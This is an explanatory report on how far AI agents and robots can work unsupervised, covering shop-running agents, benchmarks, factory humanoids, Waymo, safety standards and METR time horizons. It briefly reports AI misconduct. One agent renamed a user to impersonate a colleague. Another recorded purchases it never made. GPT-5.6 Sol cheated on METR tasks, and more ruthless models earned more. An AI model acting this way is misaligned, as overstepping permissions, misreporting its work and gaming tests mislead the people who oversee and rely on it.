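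Newer models don't always score higher. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but behaved better than several earlier Claude models. Petersson has also noted that more ruthless models made more money in tests. A lower score may therefore mean that a model is less able to run a shop, or that it behaves more honestly.

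TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a software firm, with files, a chat system and colleagues played by AI. Its 175 tasks cover programming, administration, finance and personnel. Half of a task's score depends on the share of checkpoint points an agent earns, and the agent gets the other half only if it finishes the task, so an agent that earns three points out of four scores 37.5%. When the benchmark came out in December 2024, the best agent finished 24% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the right colleague in the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

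The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects from professional freelancers, in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it, with no partial credit. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved so much since then that neither of these scores reflects what agents can do now, but the difference between them shows how much a score depends on the tasks and the standard for success.

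### Why long jobs are harder

Running a business takes many successive decisions, so even a small error rate makes a mistake likely at some point. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and each step's success is independent of the others, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is about 13% (0.98^100). Measures of single tasks, such as the time horizons that the research group METR publishes, do not show how well an agent would perform over a year of them.

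Real agents can correct some of their mistakes. If a check catches half the errors and the agent then fixes them, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%. The table shows the effect of better checks.

| Errors caught and fixed | Errors left per step | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 13% |
| Half | 1% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 98% |

Good checks therefore help a great deal, but a long enough task will probably still contain an uncorrected error. With 90% of errors fixed, the chance of getting 1,000 steps right is back down to about 14%.

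The calculations also assume that errors are independent, and in the trials they often weren't. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many of the same blind spots, so Cash could miss the same errors that Claudius made.

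Making Claudius follow a procedure worked better. It had to look up the price and delivery date before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes it made.

Memory is another difficulty, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, but the software starts trimming the text the agent can see at about 69,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames this limit for Mona's needless orders, which included 3,000 rubber gloves. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account when placing new ones. Agents can keep notes, but the notes have to be accurate. The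 agent at Fortune recorded purchases it had never made. A false note like this is worse than no note because it gives the agent a reason not to check.

People also look for an agent's weak points. An agent that makes errors in 2% of its dealings with honest customers may make them much more often with people who have discovered which requests work, since they can repeat those requests and tell their friends. Claudius's customers persuaded it to give discounts, and one employee convinced it that a man called Mihir had been elected the company's chief executive. Anthropic suspects that much of this comes from training models to be helpful, which makes them act more like a friend than a shopkeeper.

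### Do the failures matter for more important work?

Optimists can point to how quickly the vending machine agents improved. Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks in less than a year, and a later agent detected a forged letter. If the main problems are memory, tools and gullibility, developers can work on all of them, and the next café may do better.

But Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions at around the same time, so its results don't show how much the newer models contributed. Its staff had also grown tired of trying to trick Claudius. Andon Labs moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI, but the café still had no fresh food in November. Petersson says that agents do best in simple operations. It seems that AI can now manage a vending machine with some help but can't yet manage a café.

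Sceptics object that even a profitable café would prove little about critical roles. Andon Labs can afford to lose its budget, and it employs the workers itself, so their pay doesn't depend on the agent. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* notes that Skyfall deliberately looked for a small company without the legal and reputational risks of a larger one. Few firms could treat a missing payment to a supplier or a wrong dose given to a patient as a useful finding.

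Paying a large manufacturer's suppliers may be a simpler job than running a café, despite the difference in size, because the documents are standardised and the software can enforce limits. The more important difference is how much one error can cost. A shop can waste $500 in one week and still have a good year, but an agent that pays suppliers correctly for 51 weeks has had a bad year if it then sends $5 million to a fraudster.

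Profits over a few months can't show that such errors are rare enough. If an agent makes 3,000 independent decisions without a serious error, a firm can be about 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. An agent that makes 50 large payments a month would need five years to make that many, and the firm would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

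## How autonomous are factories and warehouses?

A few factories can run for days with nobody on site, but most need workers on every shift. Those that run unattended rely mainly on conventional machines that repeat programmed movements. AI lets robots handle parts that vary, and manufacturers have begun trying such robots on production lines. Most of these robots still fail too often to work without a person nearby. Some warehouse robots are more reliable, and driverless taxis carry passengers with only occasional remote help.

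### Lights-out production

Lights-out production is manufacturing with no workers on site. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has done it since 2001. Its robots built about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The company turned off the lights, heating and air conditioning.

A conventional robot arm doesn't need AI. It moves to a fixed point, closes its gripper and carries the part to another fixed point. This works because the factory delivers an identical part to the same place every time. Without a camera, the arm would miss a part that arrived two centimetres out of place. Engineers solve the difficult problems beforehand, when they design the feeders, clamps and conveyors that hold everything in position.

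That much preparation is only worthwhile if a factory makes large numbers of identical products. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* explains that smaller manufacturers often switch products and still load their machines by hand, because a conventional robot arm can't adapt directly when the tools change. Conventional arms also have trouble with soft packages. People also have to repair the machines and check what they make. A Philips razor factory in the Netherlands had 128 robots but kept nine people to inspect the results. As a compromise, staff at some machine shops load the machines during the day and leave them to cut metal overnight.

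The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts about 5 million industrial robots in use, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one robot for every 66 employees. Even Singapore, which ranks second with 873, has more than eleven employees for each robot.

Most of these robots have little freedom to decide anything. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) note that the large majority follow a script or are controlled remotely by a person. Most of the over one million robots in Amazon's warehouses also have limited autonomy.

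### What AI adds to a robot

A robot with learned control uses a model trained on examples to convert input from its cameras and other sensors into movements. The most advanced robots use a foundation model, which the developer first trains on a large, varied dataset, such as video and recordings of other robots, and then fine-tunes for a particular job. To teach the robot another job, staff can collect new demonstrations instead of writing a new program. Rivière and Denain cite tests by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, in which a model trained this way matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

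Warehouse picking is the clearest success so far. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage and adjusts its grip to each. It works at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. According to Rivière and Denain, roboticists estimate that such robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. These estimates come from interviews, but firms probably wouldn't keep paying for a robot that dropped one item in ten.

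Moving around is easier for a robot than handling things, because it can safely be 10 cm off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. Mining companies run thousands of self-driving haulage trucks with very little human oversight, and about 117,000 of the professional service robots shipped in 2025 were for transport and logistics.

Robots with learned control, like software agents, are hard to predict, and small changes in their surroundings can greatly affect how they perform. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену*, a Russian review of factory robots, describes one that had learned a job at one workstation and failed at the next, where the equipment, layout and lighting were slightly different. Rivière and Denain found that few demonstrations test robots on new objects or in new places, and they advise against assuming that robots would cope with either.

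This makes certification harder than for a scripted arm, because an engineer can check every position a scripted arm will pass through. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) acknowledges that AI makes testing, validation and human oversight of robots more complex.

### Humanoid robots on the production line

Humanoid robots attract the most attention because they could, in principle, take over a person's workstation without the firm rebuilding it, but they are still rare. The federation counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*. Buyers wanted many of these to collect training data rather than to do a job, and carmakers usually tested fewer than ten each.

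Shipments have since risen quickly. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids of all kinds shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. Shipment figures don't measure how many of these robots do useful work, so the results of individual trials are more informative.

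In one of the better-documented trials, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses up to 15 Kuavo humanoid robots from Leju Robotics to load and unload parts. After a year, they had run for about 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker.

By those numbers, the robots have done little work so far. At 40 seconds each, 60,000 parts take about 670 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all the robots, or roughly 70 hours each in a year. One skilled worker could load the same number of parts in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of work.

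The robots also took a lot of preparation. When they arrived, they couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 rounds of gripping practice. City News Service reports that success rates above 95% are feasible in a laboratory, but a real workshop has oil stains, changing light and people walking past. Developers needed data from the production line to get above 98%.

Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, published a video on 3 November 2026 of two humanoid robots working a shift of about eight hours in its car factory. They moved side panels for the cars' centre consoles from containers to racks. Xiaomi says the robots kept up with the line and corrected some errors themselves. Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* points out that the company didn't publish the number of parts, the success rate, or how often people stepped in.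 The video is also edited and sped up, in places a hundredfold, so viewers can't work out these figures themselves.

Xiaomi had published success rates earlier in the year for a humanoid robot fitting fasteners: 90.2% over three hours in March, and 98% for the same job in July. The failure rate fell by about four-fifths in those four months. Xiaomi gave no such figures for November, so it is unclear whether the robot worked the eight hours alone or needed a person to rescue it, say, every ten minutes.

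BMW's trial with the American company Figure AI lasted longer, running for 11 months from late 2024. A Figure 02 robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, placed metal parts into the fixtures that hold them for welding. It contributed to more than 30,000 cars, though only at this one step. Vedomosti reports that the robot tended to overheat and that its tightly packed forearms were hard to repair. Its successor, Figure 03, arrived in June 2026 and has a harder job, sorting loose parts from large containers onto trolleys in the right order.

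Figure's robots have become much faster. In an earlier hour-long demonstration that Rivière and Denain reviewed, one handled packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. In May 2026 Figure staged a ten-hour contest on a similar task, in which its robot processed 12,732 packages and a person, who took breaks for lunch and the toilet, processed 12,924. Vedomosti's reporter saw the robot place two boxes wrongly in five minutes. At its average pace it would have handled about 106 boxes in that time, giving an error rate of around 2%, although five minutes is a very small sample.

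The table gives the success rates that companies have reported for robots with human-like arms.

| Robot | Job | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HMND 01, at Siemens in Erlangen | Moving containers for over eight hours | Above 90% |
| Apollo 2, at Mercedes-Benz | Trials at two car plants | 96% |
| Digit, in warehouses | Moving containers | About 98% |
| Kuavo, at ZhaoFeng | Loading bearing parts | Above 98% |
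| Xiaomi's humanoid, July | Fitting fasteners | 98% |
| AgiBot G2, at Longcheer | Electronics production line, 64 hours | 99.99% |

The table is not a ranking, because the robots do different jobs and success may be defined differently for each. AgiBot's result, the last in the table, is still impressive. Its robot completed 64,828 operations during a live broadcast in June 2026, and at a 99.99% success rate it would have failed only six or seven times.

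GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other firms, has one of the largest plans for humanoid robots. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO could deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years. But the trials meant to justify this don't start until 2027, the rollout depends on meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety, and GXO can still decide to deploy very few.

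### How many robots can one person mind?

A robot that repeats a short task all day will fail often even if it succeeds 98% of the time. If each attempt takes 40 seconds, it makes 720 attempts in eight hours and fails about 14 times, or once every 33 minutes. If one person minds only that robot, the firm has saved no labour, even though the person has little to do.

Suppose instead that one person minds 50 such robots, and that each failure takes five minutes to fix, including the walk. The robots make 36,000 attempts in a shift.

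| Success rate | Failures per robot in eight hours | Failures across 50 robots | Time needed to fix them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 14.4 | 720 | 60 hours |
| 99% | 7.2 | 360 | 30 hours |
| 99.9% | 0.72 | 36 | 3 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.072 | 3.6 | 18 minutes |

At a 98% success rate, one of the workshop's 50 robots fails every 40 seconds, and the firm needs seven or eight people just to fix them. At ZhaoFeng's speeds, the 50 robots do the work of about 19 skilled workers, so the firm would save a net total of about eleven jobs and have to pay for the robots.

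One person can make 96 five-minute repairs in eight hours, which is enough if the robots succeed about 99.73% of the time and failures are evenly spaced. In practice, failures come in clusters, so stopped robots would have to wait. To keep the person busy for no more than half the shift, the robots need to succeed about 99.87% of the time. That requirement depends heavily on repair time, and would fall to 99.33% if a repair took one minute instead of five.

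The calculation assumes that every failure needs a person to fix it, but some robots can pick up what they drop. It also assumes that someone notices each failure. A robot that puts the wrong part in a tray and carries on doesn't trigger an alarm, so the firm also needs an inspection further down the line.

Kris Hauser, who heads Samsung's robotics laboratory, has said that factories need a success rate of about 99.99% and that 99% isn't enough, according to Business Today's *Samsung's first humanoid robot is almost here*. That is stricter than the result for 50 separate robots, but on many production lines the robots depend on each other. If a product passes through 50 robots in turn and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 5% of products will have a fault. At 99.99%, about 0.5% will. A stoppage at one station can also hold up all the others.

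Most of the humanoids in the trials fail 100 to 1,000 times as often as this standard allows. AgiBot's result suggests that a robot can meet the standard on one narrow task, at least for 64 hours.

### Samsung's plan for 2030

Samsung plans to automate factory decisions as well as manual work. Samsung (2026) announced in March that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-driven factories" by 2030. AI agents would handle quality control, production and logistics, from the arrival of materials to the shipping of finished goods. Robots would operate production lines, carry materials and assemble products, and others would look for hazards in areas dangerous to people. In the full announcement, published by Zawya, the Samsung executive YoungSoo Lee describes factories in which AI "independently executes optimal decisions".

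In a conventional factory, managers decide which order to produce first, when to stop a machine for maintenance and whether a batch is good enough to sell. Mistakes in these decisions can spread much further than a robot's handling errors. If a robot drops a phone screen, Samsung loses one screen, but if an AI quality-control agent sets the inspection limit too loosely, the company could ship faulty screens from every line that uses the limit until somebody notices.

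Samsung plans to use digital twins, which are detailed simulations of its factories, to test changes before they take effect. This should catch many bad decisions, as long as the simulation matches the real factory. The Korea Herald (2026) reported that the company also had a governance strategy to strengthen oversight as agents spread, but the March announcement doesn't specify which decisions would still need a person's approval or how many people would remain on site. An AI-driven factory could have anywhere from no workers to thousands who take instructions from software.

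Samsung has a tight schedule for automating its own factories. *Late to the race* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that the company wants to automate more than 100 of them, and quotes an analyst who expects serious testing of humanoids on production lines to begin in 2027. Samsung has only recently shown a humanoid prototype to its board. But an agent that schedules production or inspects images of products doesn't need a robot body, so Samsung could hand over many decisions before it has robots to do the manual work.

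### Waymo's driverless taxis

Factories publish little about how often people help their robots. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes much more, and its cars have driven enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers.

A Waymo car drives itself and requests advice from a remote worker in confusing situations, such as when a lane is blocked. The software can use or reject the advice. The remote workers don't steer, and only a specialist team based in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

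In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo (2026) reported that the fleet was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they are never idle, so the cars must drive themselves nearly all the time. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* notes that Waymo hasn't disclosed how often the workers step in.

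This is a form of minimal supervision, since the remote worker handles only the cases the car refers to them. It fails if the car makes a mistake without detecting anything unusual, because it then doesn't refer the case.

Remote workers can also give bad advice. Senator Ed Markey investigated remote assistance at seven driverless-vehicle companies. All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. The companies also set their own limits on the signal delay between car and worker. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 29 metres in a second, so even a short delay means the worker sees where the car used to be. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

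Waymo's safety record is good. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious crashes. It would be hard to explain a difference this large entirely by Waymo selecting favourable data, as some critics argue it does.

Even so, California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of them had driven into a closed construction area on Route 101, south of San Francisco, though Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the taxis' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway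 rides in all five areas where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

An excellent average safety record can hide a weakness in one situation. A car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, even if a worker had just stepped out of the way. Since the whole fleet runs on the same software, a weakness in one car is probably a weakness in all of them. Three human drivers might also follow one another into a closed lane, but other drivers would be unlikely to keep repeating the mistake for months.

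Waymo had already tried to stop its robotaxis from entering freeway roadworks. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It later resumed the rides, and the cars entered roadworks again. A software update to a learned system in a factory also needs testing in the conditions where the system failed, because nobody can confirm the repair by reading the code.

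The ban left Waymo's city service running. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed it and called it a firmer response than regulators had given before, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). A factory can restrict a robot in the same way, for example by letting it carry boxes at night but not in an aisle where people walk.

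### Safety when nobody is watching

Since an industrial robot can injure someone before a supervisor can react, factories use safeguards that work whether or not anyone is watching. The simplest is a fence. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the robot, so the robot can't hit anyone even if its program is wrong. Amazon's Vulcan robot works in an area without people for much the same reason.

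Where there is no fence, a laser scanner can measure how far away people are and slow or stop the robot as they approach. The distance needed depends on how fast the person and robot are moving and how long the robot takes to stop. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner and brakes need half a second to stop the robot, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. A robot moving towards them at one metre per second could cover up to 0.5 metres. It must therefore begin to stop when the person is at least 1.3 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors.

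Some robots are allowed to touch people if they do so gently. These are usually light, rounded arms that limit their speed and force and stop on contact. The limits have to suit the job, because an arm that is harmless carrying a sponge can be dangerous carrying a knife.

An emergency stop has to work independently of the AI, because a faulty model might not respond to a command to stop. The button triggers a separate safety controller, which either cuts power to the motors immediately or brakes them first and then cuts the power. Engineers usually duplicate the controller's important parts so that a single fault can't disable it. The controller can also enforce speed limits and forbidden areas, whatever movement the AI commands.

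These safeguards protect people from a moving robot, but they don't check whether it is doing its job properly. A robot can stay within its speed limit and still ruin a whole batch of parts.

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including the tool the robot holds and the people around it. The new edition includes guidance on working beside robots, which used to be in a separate document. It also covers cybersecurity, because an intruder who can change a robot's speed limit can make it dangerous.

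The standard relies on a risk assessment of a particular installation doing a particular job. This suits a robot that welds the same joint for ten years better than it suits a robot controlled by a learned model. One of the main advantages of the second kind is that staff can give it a new job in an afternoon, but if that job involves sharper tools or heavier parts, someone has to repeat the assessment, which may cancel out the programming time saved. The standard also has no general test of whether a learned model will choose sensible movements.

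Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) identified risk assessment as a critical bottleneck that was already slowing firms down as they began using robots without safety fences. The German study was based on a survey of 203 European automation professionals and 20 interviews. A firm under pressure to use its new robots might be tempted to treat each new job as a minor variation on the old one to avoid another assessment.

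Cutting the power, the usual emergency stop, can make a walking robot more dangerous. A fixed arm with brakes stays where it is when the power goes off, but a humanoid on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance, so it falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. It needs to sit or crouch first, which takes time and working software. An ISO committee is still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively. In the meantime, firms can keep walking robots away from people or choose a humanoid upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base, which stays upright with the power off. BMW is testing robots of this kind in Leipzig, and Siemens is using them in Amberg.

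## What could firms hand over by 2031 and by 2036?

By 2031 AI systems will probably be able to do most routine programming and office work unsupervised, as well as some projects that would take a person weeks. Firms will probably hand over less, because they have to trust the results, reorganise their work and decide who pays for mistakes. Forecasts for 2036 differ too widely to support a single estimate. Robots will probably lag behind software in both years.

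### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much work an AI can do alone is the time horizon, which the research group METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR predicts that an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours will succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster.

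*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's 50% horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

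GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of under four minutes. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and estimated the rest.

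In June 2026 METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs where it cheated as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR has since added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones for an update published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, has used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

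### Extending the trend

METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 130 days since 2023. At that rate, starting from 16 hours on 8 May 2026, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in July 2027, after 3.4 doublings or 440 days. It would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in October 2028, after about seven doublings or 906 days.

The table does the same calculation for higher success rates.

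| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Reaches a working day | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | Already passed | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | November 2026 | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | October 2028 | May 2030 | August 2031 |

The bottom row is much less certain than the others. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The four-minute figure comes from extending a curve through the 50% and 80% figures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that such a curve fits badly at this length, since 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the true figure could be several times larger or smaller. METR does expect horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

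The other dates are not very sensitive to measurement errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 130 days per doubling, an error that large would shift each date by about five months. METR's range for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, puts the one-working-year horizon between May 2028 and June 2029.

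Whether the trend continues matters far more. If it does, the 50% horizon would reach nearly 500 working years by the end of 2031. No one could test a horizon that long, and no firm gives one person a job of that length. The extrapolation is useful for perhaps the next three years and is almost no guide to 2036.

### What the time horizon leaves out

A firm that finds out which tasks an agent always gets right can hand those over even while the agent's average success rate is poor. A 50% success rate doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task. On tasks of about the length of its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a firm wouldn't let an agent work alone if it failed half the time, but that doesn't rule out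 handing over the tasks it always gets right. He adds that a software engineer's real job may include overseeing projects that last months or years.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since each is self-contained and software can score the result. Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none involve working with other agents and very few heavily penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges much of this. It compares its human testers to new hires, who lack the background knowledge of someone already in the job, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

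Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents can reliably handle only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks indicate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

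Part of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. Naam notes that an expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers would. That would still leave the benchmarks three or four times too optimistic. But agents are also improving at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) found that unaided success had risen from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. Success also ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work, so an average horizon is a poor guide to any particular role.

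Agents are weakest where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

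METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons for several fields outside software, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Many roles consist of short, repeated tasks, which don't require an agent with a long time horizon. METR would count solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Paying suppliers is similar, since each invoice might take a clerk ten minutes. Agents' time horizons passed ten minutes long ago, but an agent that is right 99% of the time still gets 100 out of 10,000 invoices wrong. Before handing over this role, a firm needs to know how often the agent errs on short tasks and how much the worst errors cost. Longer horizons matter more for roles such as developing a product or managing a project.

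### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

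These dates imply a sharp slowdown. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so to reach eight hours during 2030 it would have to double roughly every two years, compared with every 130 days in METR's data. Respondents also expected an 80% horizon of three to four hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached that range on 8 May, before the survey closed. By the benchmark-based estimates that Naam cites, the best models may already have reached eight hours.

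The panel is more cautious about AI replacing people altogether. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast for when is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a chance of about 20% that they agree by 2039, and the chance by 2036 is somewhat lower.

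The panel's ratings of AI's expected impact by 2040 have risen since the first wave in the summer of 2025. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

The AI Futures Model gives much earlier dates. It comes from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. The model forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In a 2026 update, the group judged that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a company would reach that point in mid-2027. One of the forecasters gives a 60% chance that this happens by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The group now relies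 less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon would make programmers replaceable.

All the model's dates are based on AI advancing as fast as is technically possible, without accounting for new laws, deliberate slowdowns or anything else that might hold development back.

People who expected fast AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

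Forecasters haven't always been so wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits predictions for 2026 made on 14 January and finds in February that those about software already look much too conservative.

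Most of these forecasts concern test scores, though, and people can underestimate how fast scores rise while overestimating how fast firms change.

### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument that firms will change slowly comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It distinguishes between improving AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption may take decades because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their procedures.

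Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Similarly, a firm that gives agents to its accounts department may save little until it also changes its approval rules, records and supplier contracts.

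Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and power companies need evidence that a system works in their own conditions, which takes time to collect however capable the model is. Such firms also face regulators and may have to pay for the harm their systems cause. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more of their working time controlling AI, because firms will want to keep that role for humans.

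The speed of change in programming is evidence against them. Claude Code's automatic review became the default within five months of its launch. Agents can also use the same software, files and email as employees, so firms can start using them without the kind of rebuilding that factories needed for electric motors. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Customers are buying AI quickly, although revenue doesn't measure how much of the work goes unsupervised.

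Competition may also push firms to hand over work to agents sooner. A new company can design its work around agents from the start, and older rivals may have to follow or lose customers. This is most likely in low-stakes online businesses and less likely in aviation or medicine, where a newcomer needs the same licences as existing firms.

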